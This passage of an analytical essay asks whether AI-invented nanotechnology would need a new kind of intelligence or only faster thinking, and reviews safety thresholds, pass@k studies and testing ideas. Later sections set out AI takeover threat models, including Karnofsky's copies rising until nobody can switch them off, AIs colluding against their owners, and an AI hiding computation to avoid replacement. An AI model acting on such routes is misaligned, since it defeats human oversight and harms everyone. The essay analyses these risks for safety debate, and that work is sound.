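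OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. An AI reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has one threshold for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

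| Definition or threshold | Level of performance | Multiple of speed or pace |
|---|---|---|
| Technology research (Bostrom) | Enough to develop advanced technologies | None |
| STEM-level AGI (Bensinger) | Human-level reasoning in the hard sciences | None |
| Top of the DeepMind scale | Better than every person | None |
| Superhuman coder (AI Futures) | At least the best engineer | 30 times the speed, 30 times the number |
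| Superintelligence (AI Futures) | Twice the best professionals' lead over the median | None |
| Anthropic threshold | Replaces all its researchers | Or twice the earlier pace |
| OpenAI "High" | A mid-career engineer for every researcher | None |
| OpenAI "Critical" | Superhuman research scientist | Or five times the 2024 pace |
| Google DeepMind thresholds | Replaces any team improving AI | Or "substantially" faster progress |

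The multiples are small compared with what a general speedup could provide. Under the rule that research pace rises with the 0.75 power of the number of researchers, Anthropic could double its pace with about 2.5 times as many people, and OpenAI could increase its pace fivefold with about 8.5 times as many, if they had enough computing power. A narrow speedup that only made programming much faster might also be enough. Meeting one of these thresholds would therefore show that AI is speeding up a company's research, but not that the AI thinks in a way the company's researchers cannot.

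Even a twofold change in the pace of progress is hard to detect. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a central estimate that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, with AI responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which are rare in molecular engineering. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

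The share of work that AI does can rise sharply while the pace of work rises much less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites an Anthropic figure that AI did 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. If people had stopped doing that 26 per cent and spent their time on the rest, they would have finished about 1.35 times as fast.

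Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models. In the same week, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy, so people comparing determinations from different years need to check which definition applied.

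### The "precursor" traits in the proposed US ban

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the first condition in the bill as unveiled is that the AI exceeds human cognitive ability. An AI exactly as capable as a person would meet the first condition in the summary but not the one Cappelletti reports. Under Cappelletti's version, a court might have to decide whether an AI that thinks like a person but ten thousand times faster exceeds human ability.

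The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, describes this as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It says the bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and one concerning hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

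Some of these traits make sense as early warnings. Automating AI research, for example, is the start of the indirect route to nanotechnology. But an AI can deceive people without being good at science, and simple software can modify itself. Reason also objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use, because the sponsors said in September that current models could automate research to build smarter AI. Legislators who want to stop development early may accept that. But a trait that systems already had when the bill appeared cannot show that a later system has crossed a threshold into a new kind of intelligence.

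### Would enough attempts make up the difference?

A more direct test is to give a weaker model many attempts at a problem that a stronger one has solved. If the weaker model eventually succeeds, the stronger one was only more efficient, but if it never does, the stronger one may have an ability that more attempts cannot replace.

Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. They usually make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate

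pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and gets two right. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and in 56 of them all three are wrong. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent, although a single attempt succeeds only 20 per cent of the time.

The number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that, on a test of ten problems, model A has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem at each attempt, while model B always solves six and never solves the other four. B will almost certainly solve more problems if each model gets one attempt per problem, but A will almost certainly solve more if each gets 50.

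| Attempts at each problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 5 | 41% | 60% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 60% |

Model B is far more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but model A can reach more of the problems.

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They studied the training behind models such as o1, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the untrained ones usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was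 about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue's group concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and even left them unable to find some others. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked answers could solve problems it had missed before.

One difficulty is that a model can guess the right answer. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the answer to any given problem. Yue's group read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes and found that most of those problems had at least one sound solution. In June 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on two years of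 AIME problems, however many attempts each model had. However, another AI judged the reasoning, and it could have made mistakes.

Later experiments found new abilities more directly. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps, far longer than usual, on a wide mixture of mathematics, code and logic puzzles. On some puzzles the original model failed every attempt and the trained one succeeded reliably. The gains were largest where the original had been weak, and where it had been good the trained model sometimes did worse given many attempts, as Yue's group would have expected. Yiyou Sun and colleagues built families of programming problems that a model could not solve in a large number of attempts. They first rewarded the model for programs that passed some of the tests, then only for programs that passed all of them. It made almost no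 progress for a long time, then its success rate climbed quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

However, Fang Wu and colleagues reported in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) that trained models lost access to more correct solutions than they gained. This probably conflicts less than it seems to with the studies that found gains, because brief training on problems a model sometimes solves mainly makes it more consistent, while longer training with rewards for partial success can teach it something new. The new ability may still be a combination of old skills. In an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, a model that already knew some made-up operations on text learned to chain two of them and could then manage longer chains.

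A weaker model's failure in all of 1,024 attempts would not establish a qualitative shift. If its chance of success is one in a million per attempt, it will fail all 1,024 about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each attempt takes an hour at the speed of a human brain, a million copies running ten thousand times faster would make ten billion attempts in an hour, and about 10,000 would succeed. Independent attempts are also a poor model of a research community, because researchers build on one another's partial results. A lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks when it is right, someone can find the positions one at a time in at most 300 tries.

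Testers can estimate a model's very small chance of completing a task by breaking the task into steps. If the model has a 1 per cent chance at each of five steps, its chance at the whole task is one in ten billion, which a tester can estimate from a few hundred attempts at each step. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed this method and a related one, in which an expert picks the best of several suggestions at each step. Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research tested both in 2024 and found that they often underestimated how frequently a model succeeded. Such an underestimate would make a speedup look like a change in kind.

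The test also works only where somebody can recognise a correct attempt, which is much easier in mathematics than in mechanosynthesis.

### Discoveries after a model's cutoff

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training an AI only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would test whether an AI can come up with new concepts, which some sceptics think it cannot do. The model could not have read about the theory in its training data, and everyone agrees that the theory was worth finding.

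A few people have built suitable models. A group at the University of Zurich trained a family called Ranke-4B on historical texts, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, mainly so that historians could explore what people of the time took for granted. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a larger model trained on English texts from before 1931. Those texts predate computers, but after seeing examples, talkie could write a few very simple programs. Michael Hla tested the physics directly by training a small model on texts from before 1900 and describing later experiments to it. Some of its answers resembled the right ideas, such as light coming in definite amounts of energy, but it did not work out a theory.

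We can learn little about today's best models from these failures. Much less text survives from before 1931 than exists now, and computers make errors when they transcribe old print, so a historical model is much weaker than a modern one of the same design. It can also pick up modern knowledge from a later preface or a misdated book, or get help from the tester's questions. For example, a tester who asks whether falling and floating in space might be the same thing has already done part of Einstein's work.

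A test on current science shows how easily an AI can be given part of the answer by accident. In 2025 Google gave its "AI co-scientist" a question that José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent years answering. The question was how certain pieces of DNA, which travel between bacteria inside viruses, come to be in so many different species. Within two days the AI's top suggestion was the group's own unpublished answer, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. It later emerged that the AI had received a 2023 paper by the same group that already contained an important part of the idea. The AI still made a useful connection, but a smaller one than the first reports suggested.

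Even a clean success with general relativity could not show a qualitative shift. A person has already made the discovery, so human-level minds had a reasonable chance of making it with roughly the time and resources Einstein had. A success would show that AI can do a kind of thinking that a general speedup requires. Moving the cutoff back to, say, 1860 would make the task harder, but we couldn't compare the AI with a human team, since every living physicist has heard of relativity.

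For nanotechnology, recent results would make a better test than famous ones. For example, CBN's germanium tool often failed on bare silicon. Testers could ask a model trained before the company's scientists published this, and experienced surface chemists who had not read the paper, to predict the result from the structure of the tool and the surface. With a few dozen unpublished results like this, they could compare the AI with both the chemists and the best simulations. The test needs no new experiments, and it targets knowledge of reactions, which may be the hardest to gain through better thinking. An AI that only matched a good simulation would save time, but one that was right where both the chemists and the simulations were wrong would have found something new in the existing evidence.

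### Experiments per advance

When experiments are the slowest part of a project, the number an AI needs matters more than how fast it thinks. A tester could give an AI and an expert team the same equipment and goal, such as making a tool that places carbon correctly 99 times in 100, and count how many experiments each uses.

Chemists have already run a comparison of this sort. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Benjamin Shields and colleagues tested a program that uses the results so far to choose the next experiments. They first measured a reaction under all 1,728 combinations of ingredients, temperatures and concentrations they were considering. Then 50 expert chemists and engineers played a game, choosing conditions in batches of five, seeing the yields and trying to find the best combination. The experts made better first choices than the program, but after a few batches the program was ahead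 on average.

This program knew almost no chemistry, so its win doesn't show that it had a better kind of mind than a chemist. It won because the chemists had already reduced the problem to a list of 1,728 options, and computers are better at keeping track of that many. A more meaningful test would have to leave the options open, so that a contestant could change the surface or redesign the microscope. CBN's biggest advance, for example, was swapping the tip and the workpiece, which would not have been on anyone's list of reaction conditions.

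A team can also need far fewer experiments through luck alone. Suppose two teams are equally good and each experiment has the same small chance of success. A given team will need less than a tenth as many experiments as the other in about one of every 11 comparisons. If both teams pursue five separate goals and the tester compares their total experiments, this happens less than once in a thousand comparisons. Five goals in mechanosynthesis would be a large research programme, so the first such tests will probably have to use quicker chemistry.

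Extra thinking time alone reduces the number of experiments needed, so the fairest comparison would be with an earlier, roughly human-level model that has at least as long to think. If the new model still needs only a tenth as many experiments, the difference comes from the quality of its thinking. Whether that counts as a qualitative shift depends on how many experiments the budget allows.

### An unsolved stage of nanotechnology

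All these tests are substitutes for the task itself. An AI could instead attempt a stage that nobody has reached, such as a guided reaction on diamond or a motor made by mechanosynthesis. The Feynman Grand Prize would serve as a harder version of this test. Since 1996 the Foresight Institute has offered $250,000 to whoever builds and demonstrates both a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres across and an eight-bit adding machine that fits inside one 50 nanometres across.

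A success would be strong evidence of practical ability, because the AI would have solved the problems that arose in the laboratory as well as in the theory. It would also be the hardest result for a sceptic to dismiss as an accident of the test. But people have reached new stages too, as CBN's scientists did with carbon on silicon. The field has been so small that a few hundred good researchers with enough money might be all it takes to build a motor. In that case, an AI that built one would have shown only that it could do the work faster than people.

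The test would need a comparison group. A sponsor could give two projects identical microscopes, budgets and published knowledge. One would use the new AI, and the other would use experts with as many copies of an earlier, roughly human-level model as they could usefully run. If the new AI built a motor in a year and the other project had made no progress, the case for a qualitative shift would be fairly good. It would be much stronger if the other project continued for ten years, ran many more experiments and still failed. A single pair of projects could differ by luck, so one comparison might mislead. The sponsor would also have to decide beforehand which stage counted as success, to avoid picking whichever one the AI happened to reach.

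Failure would be harder to interpret, because the imaging problem that ended Moriarty's diamond experiments might stop an AI too. To learn anything about the AI, testers would have to record whether it foresaw the problem or proposed a way around it that worked when people tried it.

The table assumes that testers have dealt with the more obvious problems, such as leaked answers.

| Criterion | Does it separate a general speedup from a qualitative shift? | Can people apply it before the invention exists? |
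|---|---|---|
| Technology research (Bostrom) | No, fast ordinary minds could qualify | Not directly, as it has no agreed test |
| STEM-level AGI (Bensinger) | No, it sets a human-level minimum | Yes |
| Levels of AGI (DeepMind) | No, percentiles do not show how far ahead an AI is | Yes |
| Superhuman coder (AI Futures) | No, speed and numbers are part of the definition | Yes |
| Superintelligence (AI Futures) | Only if the scale measures something other than speed | In principle |
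| Company thresholds | No, faster or more numerous workers could meet them | Yes |
| Precursor traits in the Act | No | Yes |
| Weaker model with many attempts | Partly, for a given problem and number of attempts | Yes, where someone can check the answers |
| Past discovery after a cutoff | No, because people made the discovery | Yes |
| Predicting unpublished experiments | Partly, if chemists and simulations both fail | Yes |
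| Experiments per advance | Partly, if the weaker minds have as long to think | Yes |
| Unsolved stage of nanotechnology | Only with a well-resourced comparison group | Yes, for the earlier stages |

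## How much does the case for catastrophe depend on the answer?

The kind of AI catastrophe Yudkowsky fears requires an AI whose goals conflict with ours and that can overcome human resistance. People usually cite nanotechnology as evidence for the second condition. An AI that invented it might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other resources large enough to let the AI take complete control of the world.

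Most of that lead would come from how quickly the machines multiply. By the figures in *Nanosystems*, a rival who started a day later would have several hundred times less equipment. After a week's delay, the gap would be a factor of about 10^18, but energy and raw materials would run out long before then. *If Anyone Builds It* accordingly says that a lead of a few months could plausibly be enough to destroy all competitors. But if the first crude machines took a month to double in number, a rival a month behind would have half as much equipment, which is hardly decisive.

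### A lower bound

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, used nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He argued more generally that a sufficiently powerful mind with a reasonable connection to the outside world could soon manage without human infrastructure. He chose nanotechnology as the example because Drexler and others had worked out in detail what physics would allow. On this view, an AI that found something better would use that instead, so people should expect to lose at least as badly as they would to nanotechnology.

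*Nanosystems* can support a lower bound on what molecular machines would do once built. A lower bound on what an AI could do also requires a route from today's laboratories to those machines, and there is much less evidence for one. If no practical amount of human-level thinking could find a route, the second bound applies only to an AI with a qualitatively new kind of intelligence.

The nanotechnology example explains how an AI could stop needing people. AI runs on chips and power plants that people build and maintain, so an AI that got rid of people without replacing their work would soon stop running. Self-replicating machines could take over all of that work at once. Ordinary robots might too, but somebody would have to build a great many of them first.

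Yudkowsky's description of a dangerous AI is broader than this example. Some of the cases he lists involve nanotechnology, but he also lists an AI that can manipulate people as if they were machinery and an AI that can break into enough computers to build a smarter AI.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology as an example of how an AI might prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a careful group builds a powerful AI and keeps it under control. Other groups will soon be able to build one too, and some will be less careful. In a 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky guessed that the first few groups would have between three months and two years for one of them to carry out a pivotal act, a feat large enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. His example was to release self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this,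 and says he has a different act in mind that he prefers not to name. He uses the example to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

This use of nanotechnology makes alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, look much harder. Developers could not train an AI by letting it fail to build nanotechnology a million times. It would have to learn from easier tasks and apply its abilities to a very different one, and its good behaviour would have to carry over too. If a smaller feat would protect the world, developers could test the AI on something much closer to the real task. The size of the pivotal act may therefore matter more to Yudkowsky's case than whether a hostile AI would use nanotechnology.

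Yudkowsky thinks no smaller feat would be enough, because if one existed, people could carry it out now. But with a thousand times as much skilled labour, people could do many things they cannot do today. Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, answers that the AI systems Yudkowsky calls weak could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and testing defences by attacking them. It is reasonable to hope that such systems would make the world harder to attack, but it's less clear how they would stop a careless group from building a dangerous AI.

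Ngo suggested another pivotal act, using AI to solve alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI programs and understand human psychology in great detail, while an AI that designed molecular machines might not need to think about minds at all. He would have been happier if a mathematical proof could save the world, since an AI might find one without thinking very deeply. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody knows of a theorem that would stop other people from building dangerous AI.

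### Takeover without nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book". They deliberately wrote the book's takeover story without giving the AI atomically precise manufacturing. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), the AI in the story escapes its developers' control and causes a worldwide disaster, and only later becomes a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories. The supplement page *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the technologies in the last part of the story as speculative best guesses. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a superintelligence to have an overwhelming technological advantage, but they don't think it would need one.

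Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He used Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI. The same computers could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, which Karnofsky compared to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and recruit human allies until they controlled a place where nobody could switch them off. In this argument, the general speedup comes from the number of copies, and the AI uses it to win a conflict instead of to invent something.

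Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would want to defeat us and would work together, and asked whether they could. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that this leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of the world. Kraus points out that a hostile AI might face billions of people and billions of other AI agents with reasons to stop it. Companies could also use cheap AI models to read everything a more powerful one writes. Karnofsky answered that a balance of power among companies and countries would not help if their AIs sided with one another.

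A takeover by many AIs acting together depends heavily on whether AIs with different owners would cooperate. Nanotechnology would make cooperation less important, because a single AI that used it to gain a decisive strategic advantage would need no allies. Takeover is still possible without nanotechnology, but it depends on more conditions being met.

### When a favourite example looks doubtful

People who worry about AI have argued for years about whether to mention nanotechnology. *For FAI*, an online post about making the case for "friendly AI" (an older term for safe and beneficial AI), argues that including it harms the credibility of AI researchers. Its author considered molecular nanotechnology less likely than superhuman AI. The logic is sound, since a takeover that uses nanotechnology cannot be more likely than a takeover by any means. However, a specific story may be easier to believe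 because people can picture it.

The argument resumed in 2023 when titotal's review cast doubt on the diamond route. One commenter imagined a woman who keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She could still be right, but the passengers should trust her a little less. Another commenter replied that the original warning was about a saboteur on board. Exploding boilers were one possible answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship, so finding the boilers in good order is very little evidence about the saboteur.

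How far confidence should fall depends on how many other routes there are. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI wins if at least one route works, and that each has an independent 30 per cent chance of working.

| Routes at first | Chance that at least one works | Chance after ruling one out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 76% |
| 10 | 97% | 96% |

If an AI had ten independent routes, losing one would barely matter. The routes are probably not independent, so it matters why one fails. If molecular machines are physically impossible, an AI could still try the other routes. If they are possible but take decades of experiments that thinking cannot replace, the same obstacle probably affects most other new technologies an AI might want, and Yudkowsky's confidence should fall much further than in the first case. The saboteur would still have routes that use existing technology, so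 Karnofsky's argument would be weakened less than the one in "AGI Ruin".

### Earlier danger or a more sudden one

If a general speedup is enough to produce inventions on the level of nanotechnology, the danger could come from AI that is no cleverer than our best scientists but runs in enormous numbers. Such AI would probably arrive before anything with a new kind of intelligence, and tests for superhuman insight would not detect it. But governments could reduce the danger by limiting computing power, since the AI's advantage would come from how much it could think.

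If invention on this scale requires a qualitative shift, there may be a period when AI is very useful but cannot yet invent nanotechnology. Ngo hoped that AIs during this period would understand mathematics and perhaps other sciences better than people do, without having developed the kind of thinking that leads them to seek power. They could help solve alignment before more dangerous AI arrived. Kraus also thinks each generation of AI might help make the next one safe.

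Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the conditions in which an AI is weak enough to test safely differ from those in which it could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus objects that they never explain why the divide between the two conditions should be so sharp. Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming a jump like the one from chimpanzees to people, but nobody has shown that AI will make one.

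Even if AI improves gradually, it would at some point become able to win a conflict with us, and developers cannot test beforehand what it would do then. This part of Yudkowsky's argument holds with or without a jump. But if progress is gradual, the last systems that developers can safely test will be much more like the first dangerous ones, so developers will learn more from testing them.

A qualitative shift could also make matters worse. If a few hundred million human-level AIs are enough to cause a catastrophe, but preventing one takes an AI that can invent nanotechnology, the danger will come first. The period in which Ngo hoped to get help would then be dangerous too.

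### Gradual progress can still be quick

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued that AI progress will be gradual. When he and Yudkowsky discussed this in 2021, they disagreed more about what would happen before a superintelligence existed than about what it would do. Christiano expected slightly weaker AI to transform the economy first. Yudkowsky thought an AI might master molecular technology before AI had much effect on the economy.

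Their disagreement has practical consequences. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if one group suddenly gets far ahead, a lot depends on whether that group has already worked out the technical details of safety. If progress is slower, more people will have powerful AI, and the ability to influence governments and companies matters more. Yudkowsky answered that progress can look smooth afterwards, once someone knows what to plot, even if it didn't feel smooth at the time.

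So far events have followed Christiano's order more closely. AI writes software, proves famous theorems and designs proteins, while nobody has built an assembler. But gradual progress can still be fast, because an AI can pass through many intermediate levels of ability in a year if each lasts only a few weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

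### What people might notice

If experiments take up most of the time, an AI's attempt to build nanotechnology would last longer and leave more evidence. Somebody would have to order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment. An AI could automate this work, but it would have to build the robotic laboratory without nanotechnology. titotal concludes that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project "if we bother to look". That judgement covers only about the next decade and assumes AI does not begin improving itself explosively.

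One reader replied that an AI could wait weeks or months for simulations to finish, and that computing is easier to hide than a laboratory. Waiting for years would be riskier, because the AI's developers might replace it or another AI might act first.

Drexler's plans include many intermediate products that people might notice. He told Open Philanthropy (2015) that he expected development to begin with self-assembling molecular "3D printers" working in liquid and to reach mature manufacturing through a series of further steps. Each step would need its own materials, tests and repairs, which the story of an AI ordering a few proteins largely leaves out.

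Ben Snodin, who studied the strategic side of nanotechnology at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also expected clear warning signs. He thought the work would most likely be obvious for many years, with companies and universities competing as they do in AI. Even a secret project would probably attract attention, for example because the relevant scientists suddenly stopped publishing.

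The carbon experiments in Ottawa are a small test of this idea. titotal missed the company's work in a 2023 review of the scientific literature, but Snodin, a specialist looking for such projects, had named it in 2022 as one of the main efforts in the field. Snodin doubted that the project's approach, using scanning-probe microscopes, was the most promising one, but thought that unexpectedly quick progress with it might be the most likely way for the technology to take everyone by surprise.

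These signs would be less useful if AI were doing the work. Snodin listed a dramatic speedup from AI among the ways his prediction could fail. Even if people noticed a project, they might not stop it, especially if a company ran it openly and expected to make a fortune.

### Dates for AI and dates for nanotechnology

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier, largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Previously, the most bullish of them gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 per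 cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and put the median date for full automation at 2040.

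None of these dates is for nanotechnology, which would still have to be developed in the laboratory and may be impossible.

Snodin's 2022 estimate treats the two questions separately. He gave a 16 per cent chance that AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did by 2040, a 50 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that, if both were true, somebody would develop it between the arrival of such AI and 2040. Multiplied together, these give about 3 per cent. He called his numbers very made up, but they are easy to change. Raising the chance of transformative AI to 50 per cent gives a result of 10 per cent, and treating it as certain gives 20 per cent.

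The 40 per cent should probably change too, because AI that arrives in 2027 would have thirteen years to do the work, while AI that arrives in 2039 would have one. How much it should rise depends on how much laboratory time better or faster thinking can save. But even if AI were certain to succeed at anything possible, the total would be only 50 per cent, because of Snodin's doubt about whether the technology can exist.
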